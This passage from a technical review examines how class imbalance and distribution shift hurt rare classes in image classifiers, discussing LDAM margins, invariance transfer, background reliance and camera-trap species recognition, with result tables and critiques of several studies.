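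On long-tailed CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 100, LDAM alone raised accuracy from 70.4% to 73.4%, and adding deferred reweighting raised it to 77.0%. Deferred reweighting with the same margin for every class gave 75.1%, so the unequal margins contributed about 2 points. On IMDb reviews, with 90% of the negative training reviews removed, a model trained the ordinary way correctly classified 29.2% of negative reviews. A model trained with LDAM and deferred reweighting correctly classified 69.2%, while accuracy on positive reviews fell from 97.1% to 95.1%.

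For the Gaussian simulation, the fourth-root rule gives a ratio of only 1.5, which recovers less than half of the rare class's avoidable loss. Cao and colleagues derived the rule from a bound that holds for many kinds of data, and such bounds can be far from the actual error. Lyu and colleagues calculated the actual error, but only for their own model.

LDAM may also fail to produce the intended margins, because subtracting a constant from the logits matters less and less if training keeps increasing them. Cao and colleagues limit this problem by fixing the length of every feature vector and weight vector at 1, which stops the logits from growing indefinitely. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proved for linear models that multiplying the logits by class-specific numbers leads to larger margins for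 rare classes late in training. The class-dependent temperatures of Ye and colleagues are an adjustment of this kind. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) proposed a loss with a separate margin parameter for each class and derived error bounds for it.

### More classes and learned features

The theorems of Lyu and colleagues cover two classes and a flat boundary. They conjecture that a similar cut-off occurs with more classes, and they observed such a cut-off in a three-class simulation and in CIFAR-10 features with 500, 223 and 100 training images per class. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) handles any number of classes, but assumes that the class means are at right angles. Real classes are rarely so evenly arranged. For example, a deer looks more like a horse than like a truck.

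Fixed features are a more serious restriction. A ResNet-32 trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 has 64 features and 12,406 training images, or 194 images per dimension. If those features were fixed, the last layer would have little room to overfit. Lyu and colleagues show that when no flat boundary separates the data, the distortion of the training logits is smoother and fades as $n/d$ grows. The network still fits almost all its training images because the feature extractor learns to separate them. Most of its overfitting must therefore happen in the feature extractor, which is where the feature deviation measured by Ye and colleagues arises.

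Theory about learned features is less developed. *When Resampling/reweighting Improves Feature Learning in Imbalanced Classification?* analyses a simplified two-class model with a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. In one case, training without resampling or reweighting produced the best features, which agrees with the findings of Cao and colleagues.

### What a further shift would do

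Lyu and colleagues assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so their theorems do not cover the loss of accuracy under shift. We can still infer something about it, because the classifier stays fixed after training and the normal curves show how close each class is to the boundary. Suppose the signal weakens in the simulation's test inputs, as it did in the earlier two-class example.

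| Signal strength in the test data | Rare class | Common class | Either class, after the best rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 (no shift) | 74.9% | 96.9% | 89.7% |
| 1.25 | 62.1% | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| 0.75 | 47.9% | 87.3% | 70.6% |
| 0.25 | 33.9% | 78.1% | 57.2% |

The rare class loses 12.8 points of accuracy in the first step, and the common class loses 3.6. At the very start of the shift, the rare class is losing points about 4.5 times as fast as the common class. By the last row, the rare class has lost 55% of its original accuracy and the common class has lost 19%.

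When most of the rare class's curve is already across the boundary, the class can lose few points of accuracy but a large share of what it had. If the rare class makes up 2% of the data, the same first step lowers its accuracy from 12% to 7%. That is only about 5 points, but it is 39% of the original accuracy, compared with 17% when the rare class makes up 15%. A rare class loses points fastest when the centre of its curve is exactly on the boundary. Once the centre has crossed, the floor effect slows the loss of points, but the share lost keeps growing.

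Overfitting also makes the classifier sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with the classes. If the classifier had the true direction, moving an input at right angles to $\mu$ would not change its logit. The learned direction has a component of length 0.69 at right angles to $\mu$, so moving every input by 1 along that component changes every logit by 0.69. If the logits fall, accuracy on the rare class drops from 74.9% to 49.2%, and if they rise, accuracy on the common class drops from 96.9% to 87.9%. A random movement of the same length would change the logits by only about 0.01, because in 4,000 dimensions it would almost certainly be nearly at right angles to the learned direction. The harm from nuisance variation, such as a new background, therefore depends on whether it lines up with the noise that the classifier has fitted.

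## Rotated characters and photo backgrounds: invariance learned mostly for common classes

Rotating a letter or dimming the light on an animal does not change its class. A classifier is invariant to such nuisance variation if its predictions stay the same when only the angle or the lighting changes. Many kinds of nuisance variation affect every class alike, so a network could learn from its common classes to ignore them in rare classes too. If networks did this well, a handful of images might be enough to learn a rare class.

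### Characters with random rotation, shading or thickness

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this on Kuzushiji-49, a set of small images of 49 handwritten Japanese characters. They made three versions of the dataset: one with every image rotated by a random angle, one with the black background replaced by a random shade of grey, and one with the strokes thickened or thinned by a random amount. Each training image kept the same transformation throughout training, so in the rotated version a character appeared at only as many angles as it had training images.

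They then deleted training images until the $k$-th largest class had about $4{,}828/k^2$ left, with a minimum of five. Of the remaining 7,864 images, 61% are in the largest class, and 21 of the 49 classes have only five each.

Some characters are harder to recognise than others, or look more alike when rotated. Zhou and colleagues therefore built 30 datasets for each transformation, randomly reassigning the class sizes among the characters each time, and trained a network on each dataset. Averaging over the 30 networks largely rules out the difficulty of particular characters as an explanation.

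### Measuring invariance with the expected KL divergence

To measure invariance, Zhou and colleagues compared the probabilities that a network gives an image before and after a random transformation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses the difference between the two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, as one number:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{Q_j}.$$

Suppose there are two classes, and a network gives an image a 90% chance of belonging to the first.

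| Chance of the first class after rotation | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 85% | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.79 |

The expected KL divergence (eKLD) is the average KL divergence over many images and transformations. If the last three rows came from three random rotations, the average would be 0.34. Lower values mean more invariance. Zhou and colleagues computed the eKLD separately for each class, using test images.

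The eKLD does not depend on whether the predictions are correct, so a network that gave every image the same probabilities would score a perfect 0. It also does not count how often the predicted class changes. A fall from 60% to 40% changes the predicted class but has a divergence of only 0.08, less than the fall from 90% to 60%, which leaves the predicted class the same.

### Invariance by class size

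For all three transformations, the eKLD was lowest on the largest classes and rose as classes got smaller. A simpler convolutional network showed the same pattern. The same range of rotations therefore changed a network's predictions more on rare characters than on common ones. However, Zhou and colleagues did not increase the rotation in steps or report accuracy at each angle, so their curves do not measure how fast accuracy falls as rotation increases.

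They also tried delayed resampling, which trains normally for 30 passes through the data and then samples all classes equally often for the last 20. This generally lowered the eKLD for a given class size, but rare classes remained much less invariant than common ones.

Resampling repeats images without adding new angles. During the last 20 passes, each image of a five-image class appears about 32 times per pass, always at the same angle. With five random angles, the largest gap between neighboring angles averages 164 degrees, and repeating the images doesn't narrow it. With 4,828 random angles, the largest gap is typically less than one degree.

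Rare characters also have fewer handwriting samples, which could make a network less certain about them at any angle. To separate this effect from that of the variety of transformations, Zhou and colleagues built datasets in which every class started from five original images and larger classes contained more transformed copies of them. The eKLD still rose as classes got smaller, so Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the trend to the variety of transformations rather than a shortage of originals.

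The control does not rule out another explanation. The larger classes still had more training images, so the decision boundary could still favour them and leave images from rare classes closer to it. Near a boundary, the same change in the logits changes the probabilities more. If rotation lowers the gap between two logits by 1, the KL divergence is 0.007 for an image that started with a 99% probability and 0.12, or 17 times as much, for one that started at 50%. Rare classes could therefore have a higher eKLD even if rotation moved their logits no further. Resampling counteracts the boundary's bias, and the trend persisted with resampling, so this bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

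### A missing angle in otherwise balanced data

*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) largely avoided this problem by giving classes different sets of angles but similar numbers of images. Perin and Deny rotated every handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset to eight angles, 45 degrees apart. The training data included all eight angles for nine of the digits but left out the upright images of the tenth. That digit kept about seven eighths of its training images, so class frequency can explain little of the result.

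Three common kinds of network recognised new images at the training angles almost as well as the training images. They were much less accurate on the upright images that Perin and Deny left out, whichever digit those images showed. Training for more than 1,000 passes did not improve this accuracy. It rose when the training angles were more closely spaced, and with enough angles the networks recognised the missing pose.

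Their theory explains why spacing matters. A very wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, which classifies a new image by its similarity to the training images. An upright 5 gets the right label if it is similar enough to slightly tilted 5s compared with images of other digits. This happens only if the classes are distinct enough and the training angles are close enough together, and five random angles are usually too far apart. The network does not learn from the other digits that rotation leaves a label unchanged. The theory strictly applies to infinitely wide networks, but it also predicted the failures of the ordinary ones.

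Other experiments have found more transfer between classes. In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021), networks trained on transformed views of as few as 50 objects from 10 classes became invariant to the same transformations in new classes. They chose correctly among five options about 90% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, but only about 70% of the time when the viewpoint changed. The networks usually had to train on each transformation, although invariance transferred between contrast and brightness. Choosing among five options is easier than picking one of 49 characters, so a network with partly invariant features can do well on the first task and still fail the second.

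### Better features that rare classes barely benefit from

An earlier experiment with bird photographs shows how this can happen. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, fine-tuned a pretrained network on 1,000 species. They kept 900 of these species at 10 training images each and increased the number of images for the other 100. They then tested the 900 rare species twice, first with all species as possible answers and then with only the rare ones.

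| Training images per common species | Common species | Rare species, all answers allowed | Rare species, only rare answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.8% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 68.9% | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| 1,000 | 86.1% | 38.6% | 50.9% |

Van Horn and Perona conclude from the ordinary test that current networks transfer almost nothing between classes. The last column suggests that they transfer more than this, since the extra photographs of common species raised the network's accuracy at telling rare species apart by 16 points. Most of that gain disappeared in the ordinary test because the network labelled many rare birds as common species.

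The variety of common classes seems to matter too. When 10 species instead had 10,000 images each, the total number of common-species images was the same, but accuracy on the rare species reached only 37.8%. However, greater variety may have improved the features by helping the network learn more about plumage, without making them more invariant.

### Generating the missing variation

Rare classes lack variety, so Zhou and colleagues tried to supply it from the common ones. Their method, generative invariance transfer (GIT), first trains an image generator on the whole dataset without class labels. The generator takes an image and a random style code and produces a new version with different lighting, colour or background. Because the generator is not given the class, it can apply variation found in common classes to a rare one. The classifier then trains on both real and generated images,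 with each generated image keeping the label of the image it was made from.

On the Japanese characters, GIT lowered the eKLD of rare classes and made invariance more even across class sizes. It sometimes reduced invariance on the largest classes, which already had enough real variety not to benefit from GIT's imperfect images. In later experiments, GIT therefore changed only images from classes below a size limit.

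The next table gives average accuracy over all classes on balanced test sets. The traffic signs come from a German collection with 43 classes, which Zhou and colleagues reduced to between 5 and 1,907 training images per class. The other datasets have an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Long-tailed dataset | Ordinary training | Delayed resampling | Delayed resampling with GIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 68.9% | 64.5% | 75.2% |
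| CIFAR-10 | 70.7% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.7% | 41.0% | 42.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16.3% | 17.0% | 17.4% |

The traffic signs vary greatly in lighting, weather and background. Resampling alone lowered accuracy on them by 4.4 points, while adding GIT raised it by 10.7. With the LDAM loss, which gives rare classes larger margins, GIT still raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.4%. Without the size limit, GIT changed images of every class, and accuracy with resampling was only 66.2%.

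These gains don't directly measure how much accuracy rare classes lose through poor invariance. Zhou and colleagues also trained networks on the characters with an unlimited supply of the true transformation. For stroke thickness, this raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 53.6%, compared with 49.2% for GIT. For background shade, it raised accuracy only from 42.2% to 44.2%, so a lack of variety in shade seems to have been a small part of the problem. GIT reached 50.0%, which Zhou and colleagues suggest is because the generator had also learned natural variation in the characters.

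GIT's developers did not use it for rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate images. GIT also brought no improvement on iNaturalist, where the generator would have to preserve the differences between thousands of species. With ordinary loss and delayed resampling, RandAugment, which randomly applies standard image distortions from a fixed set, did better than GIT, reaching 78.8% on CIFAR-10 and 45.5% on CIFAR-100. With LDAM, GIT was ahead by about one point on each. Where people already know which distortions leave the class unchanged, learning them from the common classes may be unnecessary.

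### How a background becomes part of a rare class

Backgrounds are harder to vary by hand than angles or brightness. They can also do more harm, because a background may help predict the class in the training data.

Suppose 90% of photographs of a fox species show snow. If a training set has 500 of them, about 50 will show other ground, and the network has to recognise those foxes by the animal itself. If it has only five, there is a 59% chance that all five show snow. Nothing in the fox images then discourages the network from treating snow as part of the fox.

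Small classes also have more accidental regularities. If 100 unrelated details, such as a fence or a cloudy sky, each appear in half of all photographs of the species, about six of them will appear by chance in either all or none of a sample of five photographs. In a sample of 500, this will almost certainly not happen with any of the details.

Images of other classes can prevent such a shortcut. If the training set includes thousands of dogs in snow, snow is poor evidence for a fox. The risk is greatest when a rare class appears in a setting that few other classes share.

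The effect on accuracy depends on how much of the logit comes from the setting. Suppose in a typical photograph of a fox in snow, the animal adds 2 to the fox logit and the snow adds 5, while the dog logit is 4. The network correctly chooses fox, 7 to 4. On grass, the fox logit drops to 2 and the network chooses dog. A common class such as dog, seen in hundreds of settings, might get 6 of its logit of 7 from the animal and lose only 1 in a new setting.

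If 90% of the test foxes are in snow, as in the original collection, accuracy on foxes could be about 90%. In a summer collection where only 10% are in snow, it would be about 10%, while accuracy on dogs would hardly change. An ordinary test set can therefore hide the weakness. By contrast, the feature deviation in long-tailed CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy on rare classes even when the test images come from the same source as the training images.

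### Measuring attention to backgrounds

Two studies from 2026 looked for this reliance on backgrounds in long-tailed networks. Both use class activation maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to a class's logit. In many image networks, the feature vector $f$ is an average of vectors $F_u$ computed at $N$ locations in the image. The logit of class $c$ is then an average too, apart from any constant:

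$$w_c \cdot f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u w_c \cdot F_u.$$

The map shows the value of $w_c \cdot F_u$ at each location. If the highest values for a speedboat lie on the sea, the network recognises the boat partly by the water.

*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* compares a network trained on long-tailed CIFAR-100 with one trained on the full, balanced dataset. For each image, it measures the similarity between the two networks' class activation maps for the correct class. The maps were very similar for common classes and much less so for rare ones. The paper plots these results as a curve but doesn't give numbers for each group.

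The maps can differ even if the network isn't using the background. As the study acknowledges, the balanced network's map is an imperfect guide to where the object is, and maps can also differ because the network confuses similar classes, which happens often with rare ones. The maps are also coarse. The last layer of a ResNet-32 divides a CIFAR image into an 8 by 8 grid, and the features at each location depend on a much wider area of the image.

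Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OFBD*, separated objects from backgrounds more explicitly, using activation maps from a pretrained network to mark the background of each image. They also trained networks on the long-tailed and balanced versions of CIFAR-100, then took two measurements.

| Measurement | Common classes | Medium-sized classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two networks' average background features | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
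| Rise in the background's share of the gradient | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

The distances differ by less than 10% and are hard to interpret. Two networks trained separately may order their features differently, so the distance could be well above zero even if they treated backgrounds the same way. Chen and colleagues do not describe aligning the features or report a baseline distance between two networks trained on balanced data.

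The other, more informative measurement uses the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to small changes in the features. Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the gradient's total size came from background regions and compared it with the average share in the first passes. The increase, apparently given in percentage points, was far larger for rare classes than for common ones, so training on rare classes depended increasingly on the background. The increase is still small compared with the whole gradient, and it doesn't show how many predictions would change in a new setting.

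### Training networks to look at the object

Chen and colleagues' method, object-focused background debiasing (OFBD), keeps a region of a training image that probably contains the object and replaces the rest with part of another image. It also gives less weight to features that stand out little from the rest of the image, which it treats as background.

On long-tailed CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, adding OFBD to ordinary training raised accuracy on rare classes from 9.1% to 23.9%, while accuracy on common classes stayed at about 65%. Adding OFBD to balanced contrastive learning (BCL), a stronger method for long-tailed data, raised rare-class accuracy from 33.1% to 40.3%.

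These gains may not come only from less reliance on backgrounds. OFBD also raised accuracy by 2.1 points on the balanced CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing the region to keep. Overall accuracy was 51.8% with BCL alone, 52.2% with random regions, 52.4% with object outlines from a segmentation model, and 54.2% with a selector that learned which regions kept the image recognisable. If removing backgrounds explained most of the benefit, accurate outlines should have done better. Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping the complete object leaves too little variation, which means OFBD also works as a more general form of data augmentation.

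Shortcut-resistant distillation changes the activation maps instead of the images. For each training image of a rare class, it computes maps for the three common classes to which the network assigns the highest probabilities. It combines these maps, giving more weight to those with a compact, connected area of high values. It then trains the network to make the rare class's map more like the combined one. The idea is that a map for "ship" may locate a speedboat more reliably than a map for "speedboat" learned from a few pictures of boats at sea.

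*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* adds its distillation method to four others on long-tailed CIFAR-100, which raises rare-class accuracy by 2.3 to 3.9 points and common-class accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1. Replacing the method's combined map with a fixed central mask lowered rare-class accuracy from 31.9% to 28.7%, so the gain does not come just from drawing attention to the centre of the photograph, where objects often are.

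The study also measures attention on a long-tailed subset of Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. For a fine-tuned pretrained network, the ratio of attention on the object to attention on the background rose from 0.85 to 1.56, which means the object's share grew from about 46% to 61%. Accuracy rose from 78.4% to 83.2%. This is better evidence than the CIFAR maps because the outlines do not come from another network, but the study does not report results separately for rare classes.

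### Changing the background

Attention maps are indirect evidence. Changing the background and counting the errors is a more direct test, but the distillation study does not report one. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on ImageNet-LT, using masks to separate each object from its background. They report results for all classes together.

| Test images | BCL | BCL with OFBD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7% | 56.8% |
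| Object only | 40.2% | 42.0% |
| Background only | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Object on a different background | 31.2% | 38.2% |

With 1,000 classes, guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so 20% accuracy from the background alone is high. Some of that accuracy may come from imperfect masks that leave part of the object visible. Replacing the background also lowered accuracy more than removing it, presumably because the new background contained evidence for other classes. BCL lost 44% of its original accuracy when the background changed, and OFBD reduced this loss to 33%.

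OFBD has an advantage in this test because its training images also show objects surrounded by parts of other pictures. Real changes of setting are less abrupt, but they can also alter the lighting and the animal's distance and pose.

The test confirms that networks trained on long-tailed data depend heavily on backgrounds. It does not show that rare classes depend on them more, since the 24-point loss over all classes could come mainly from common ones. Splitting the results by class size and repeating the test on a network trained with balanced data would show whether imbalance increases the loss. Photos of animals at new camera sites provide a similar change of background without cutting and pasting.

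## Camera traps: rare animals at new sites

A camera trap stays in one place for months and photographs whatever sets off its sensor, so a few abundant species fill most of its pictures. Pictures from a new site have a different background, vegetation, light and angle, and a different mix of animals. Training a classifier at some sites and using it at others therefore combines imbalanced training data with a distribution shift, both of which occur naturally.

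The problems of rare species and new sites are also connected. The iWildCam dataset has 182 classes and comes from 323 cameras in several countries. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) reports that half of the cameras recorded fewer than five classes. No camera recorded more than 24. A rare species may appear in front of only one or two cameras, so a network can easily treat the background as part of the animal.

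### Training on North American images

The NACTI images that Liu and Burghardt used come from five locations in the United States. A cap of 100,000 images per class reduced the domestic cow images from 2.1 million and left 816,495 images in total. Some of the 48 classes are catch-all labels such as "unidentified bird". The five largest classes count as common and the next 37 as rare. The six smallest have fewer than 20 images each, so the imbalance ratio is still above 5,000.

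A separate program, MegaDetector, first located the animal in each photograph, and the classifier received only a crop around it. The crop removes much of the background but keeps the lighting, blur and pose. Reliance on backgrounds therefore probably contributes less to the problem here than it would with whole photographs.

Liu and Burghardt fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with four losses: the ordinary loss, a weighted loss and LDAM, which both favour rare classes, and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. They tested each loss with and without a schedule that cuts the learning rate to a tenth of its value whenever performance on validation images stops improving.

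Imbalance did almost no harm to accuracy on held-out NACTI images. The best network, which used LDAM with the schedule, scored 99.40% overall and 99.22% on rare classes. The ordinary loss with the same schedule did equally well on rare classes and reached 99.34% overall.

### Near-duplicate frames

The test is too easy because the random split put near-identical frames from the same burst into both the training and test sets. With 80% of images in the training set, a test image from a burst of three has a 96% chance of sharing its burst with at least one training image.

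The cap may make this problem worse for rare classes. It keeps only about 5% of the cow images, so if it picks them at random, a cow image from a burst of three has only about a 7% chance of having another image from that burst in the training set. Rare classes keep all their images and therefore nearly all their duplicates. The difference is smaller in practice because cows at one camera look alike from burst to burst, but the usual test probably still overstates accuracy more for rare species than for cows, which could hide a real gap in accuracy between them.

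### Three outside datasets

Liu and Burghardt then tested the networks on three other camera-trap collections. The table gives overall accuracy without and with the schedule.

| Training loss | ENA-Detection | Missouri | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.27% → 48.27% | 33.50% → 31.91% | 52.90% → 62.09% |
| Focal | 37.62% → 49.78% | 15.49% → 22.45% | 51.13% → 62.99% |
| Weighted | 45.03% → 51.20% | 24.53% → 32.71% | 64.45% → 63.66% |
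| LDAM | 38.77% → 52.55% | 38.95% → 35.71% | 52.55% → 63.75% |

In all three tests, the best network was far less accurate than it was on NACTI. Part of each drop comes from the distribution shift, and part comes from no longer having near-duplicates of the test images in the training data. Testing on NACTI cameras left out of training would separate the two effects, but the study does not include such a test.

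On ENA-Detection, the schedule raised accuracy by 10.0 points with the ordinary loss, and switching to LDAM added another 4.3. The schedule does not depend on class size, so most of this improvement is not evidence about imbalance. On Caltech with the schedule, LDAM was only 1.7 points better than the ordinary loss, and the weighted loss without the schedule did best.

### Nine rare species

The nine species that ENA-Detection shares with NACTI are all from the rare group. The table gives the best network's accuracy on each.

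| Species | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote | 344 | 87.79% |
| American black bear | 475 | 77.05% |
| Virginia opossum | 725 | 65.79% |
| Bobcat | 333 | 61.26% |
| Red fox | 413 | 54.72% |
| Eastern gray squirrel | 312 | 45.51% |
| Striped skunk | 297 | 21.55% |
| Wild turkey | 427 | 0.00% |
| Horse | 63 | 0.00% |

The paper lists 427 wild turkeys in its tables but 148 in its text. The count of 427 is right for this test because it matches the original dataset, the University of Missouri's *ENA24* (2016), and because the accuracies in the table combine to an overall 52.55% only with that count. With 148 turkeys, they would combine to 57.3%.

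The table includes no common species, so it can't show that rare species lost more accuracy than common ones. It does show how much accuracy varied among rare species. The rare group includes every class from 20 images up to the size of the five largest classes, and Liu and Burghardt plot the class sizes without listing them. Coyotes may have done well because they had many more training images than horses, or because they are easier to recognise in the dark.

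### Biased boundaries and missing views

Liu and Burghardt attribute the collapse in accuracy for horses and turkeys to class imbalance and domain shift acting together. The errors on horses are consistent with a decision boundary biased toward common classes. The network labelled 47 of the 63 horses as cow or red deer, both common classes, and tended to do so when the whole body was not visible. When an image gives little evidence for any animal, the class frequencies the network learned in training can determine its prediction. In the earlier example of two overlapping classes, the classifier labelled 87.5% of rare inputs as common once no signal remained.

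The horse photographs also show views that were missing from training. The NACTI horses are often blurred or partly hidden, whereas many of the ENA-Detection horses appear at night, in unusual poses or only in part. If the feature vectors of these horses lie among those of cows, no boundary can separate the two classes, and moving the boundary to classify more horses correctly would misclassify more cows.

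A bias towards common classes explains the errors on turkeys less well than those on horses. The network labelled 34% of the turkeys as wild boar, red deer or cow, the common classes that the study names, compared with 75% of the horses. Wild boar accounted for 113 of the turkeys. The network labelled another 193 "unidentified bird", which is correct but imprecise. Counting that label as correct would raise overall accuracy from 52.55% to 58.2%. Most of the training images showed turkeys in clear daylight, while in many test images they were dark, blurred or half hidden.

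Some species had accuracy near zero with every loss, and Liu and Burghardt conclude that poor features matter more than the choice of loss. Their conclusion is reasonable, but changing the loss is a weak test of the boundary because it may hardly move the boundaries of a network that already fits its training images. Logit adjustment after training would be a more direct test. If a moderate adjustment corrected most of the misclassified horses and caused few cows to be classified as horses, the boundary was the main problem; otherwise, the features were. Retraining only the last layer on some of the outside images would also help distinguish the two explanations.

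### Common species that failed

The Caltech test, like ENA-Detection, contains only rare classes. The Missouri test also includes red deer and wild boar, which are among the three most frequent labels in NACTI according to LILA BC's catalogue, *The Labeled Information Library of Alexandria*.

Accuracy fell for both common species. The best network recognised 65.48% of the red deer but only 0.05% of the wild boar, and it most often labelled the boar as red deer. Accuracy fell as severely for boar as for horses and turkeys, despite the many boar images in the training data. Missouri is the only one of the three tests with common classes, and its results don't support the idea that common classes lose less accuracy under shift.

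The schedule also had a different effect here. With LDAM, it lowered overall accuracy from 38.95% to 35.71% and accuracy on red deer from 71.55% to 65.48%, with red deer more often misclassified as domestic cow. Liu and Burghardt argue that LDAM favours rare classes by restricting the region of feature space assigned to common ones. Shifted images of a common species then fall outside that region more easily, and the schedule worsens this by fixing the boundaries more firmly late in training.

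Several of their own results do not fit this explanation:

- Accuracy on wild boar was already 0.00% without the schedule, so the schedule did not cause that collapse.
- LDAM did better than the ordinary loss on Missouri, by 5.5 points without the schedule and 3.8 points with it.
- The schedule also lowered accuracy with the ordinary loss, by 1.6 points, and raised it by 8.2 points with the weighted loss, which favours rare classes too.
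- The network confused red deer with cows and boar with red deer. LDAM sets its margins by class size, so it gives equal margins to any of these classes that reached the 100,000 cap. It would have little reason to favour one over another.

The weighted loss without the schedule offers some support for the explanation. Its accuracy on Missouri was 9.0 points below that of the ordinary loss, as expected if extra weight on rare classes harmed common ones. With the schedule, however, the weighted loss was 0.8 points ahead. The study also does not report separate results for red deer with the ordinary loss, which are needed to show that favouring rare classes caused the harm. For red deer, it shows only that, with LDAM, the network trained with the schedule recognised fewer of them than the one trained without it.

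Even that 6-point difference is uncertain. The Missouri collection has one label per sequence, so some frames labelled as deer may contain no deer. A sequence can have more than 300 frames, and a network is likely to make similar mistakes throughout a sequence, so a few long sequences could account for much of the difference. Liu and Burghardt do not report how much the difference varies between training runs.

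*Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (Liu and Burghardt, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tested the networks only on ENA-Detection and recommended LDAM with the schedule as a starting point for wildlife monitoring. The 2026 version still recommends the combination for rare species but warns that it may harm common ones. The warning is sensible because a test containing only rare species can't detect harm to common ones, though the cause of that harm in the Missouri results remains unclear.

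### Familiar and new cameras in iWildCam

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) compared familiar and new sites more cleanly in *WILDS*, a set of tests for distribution shift. They trained a ResNet-50 on 129,809 iWildCam images from 243 cameras, then tested it on images the same cameras took on other days and on images from cameras not used in training. They kept all images from a burst in the same training or test set, which avoids the worst of the duplication in the NACTI test.

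About 35% of the images in iWildCam contain no animal. A network can therefore reach a respectable accuracy by recognising empty scenes and a few common species. To give rare species more influence, Koh and colleagues also report macro F1. For each class, the F1 score combines recall, which is the per-class accuracy used so far, with precision, the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct:

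$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a species with five test images counts as much as one with 5,000. Koh and colleagues used two sets of new cameras, one for choosing training settings (validation) and one for the final test.

| Cameras | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, test | 75.7% | 47.0% |
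| New, test | 71.6% | 31.0% |
| Familiar, validation | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| New, validation | 62.7% | 37.4% |

On the test images, accuracy was 4.1 points lower at new cameras, a loss of 5%, while macro F1 was 16.0 points lower, a loss of 34%. We would expect this if accuracy fell mostly on rare species. On the validation images, however, accuracy was 19.8 points lower and macro F1 was 11.4 points lower, a loss of about a quarter for each. The familiar pattern of a small loss in accuracy and a large loss in macro F1 therefore depends on which cameras are tested. Koh and colleagues attribute the differences between sets partly to their mix of classes. For instance, the new validation cameras had fewer empty images.

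Koh and colleagues also tried reweighting the training images so that every class had equal total weight. At the new test cameras, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.8% and macro F1 from 31.0% to 26.2%. Macro F1 also fell at the familiar cameras, from 47.0% to 42.2%, so this correction for imbalance did harm even without shift. The fall in macro F1 suggests that reweighting did not improve results on rare species at the expense of common ones.

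### What macro F1 shows about rare species

A low macro F1 shows that a network does badly on many classes, even if its overall accuracy is high, but it does not show which ones. The fall from 47.0% to 31.0% across iWildCam's 182 classes could come from the rarest species, from medium-sized classes or from both. Koh and colleagues do not report results by class size.

Macro F1 can also fall when the network recognises every species as well as before. Suppose it finds 80% of the ocelots and wrongly labels 1% of all other images as ocelot. At familiar cameras, 100 of 10,000 images show ocelots, so the network finds 80 and makes 99 false detections, for an F1 score of 57% for ocelots. At new cameras, only 10 of 10,000 images show ocelots, so it finds 8 and makes about 100 false detections, and the F1 score drops to 14%. Label shift alone causes this drop, although it cannot lower per-class accuracy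 (recall), which is 80% for ocelots at both sets of cameras.

Macro F1 averages only over classes that appear in the test data, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes, so the scores for familiar and new cameras may cover different species. It is also noisy, because a species with only one or two test images counts as much as any other. Reporting recall for the same species at familiar and new cameras, grouped by number of training images, would avoid most of these problems.

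Irie and colleagues found that accuracy and macro F1 peaked at different stages of the same training run. At the new validation cameras, the most accurate version of the network scored 66.6% accuracy and 36.6% macro F1, while the version with the highest macro F1 scored 64.1% and 38.3%. At the test cameras, their accuracies were almost equal, at 68.6% and 69.0% respectively. Results at one set of new cameras are therefore a poor guide to results at another, which makes it hard to choose a network that will stay accurate on rare species at unseen sites.

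Adding unlabelled pictures of new backgrounds does not necessarily help. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added 819,120 unlabelled images from 3,215 other cameras to the iWildCam data. They tested several methods that learn from unlabelled data across eight datasets, and the methods clearly helped only on tissue slides and satellite photographs.

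### 546 cameras over time

Conditions also change at a single camera as plants grow, seasons turn and animals migrate. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (March 2026), Jeon, Tian and colleagues followed 546 cameras that had each operated for at least six months. They divided each camera's images into intervals of about 30 days. At each step, they allowed training on all the labelled images so far, then tested on the next interval. They averaged the per-class accuracies, which gives every species equal weight and avoids the problems of precision.

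Jeon and colleagues started with BioCLIP 2, which can recognise more than 800,000 species without further training. They gave it a list of the species expected at each camera. It exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras but scored between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

Ordinary fine-tuning on local images made the model less accurate. Across 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracies, average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, and it fell at every camera. The local data were severely imbalanced. The two most common species made up about 71% of a camera's images on average, or about 4,500 images, while the two rarest had about 49 between them.

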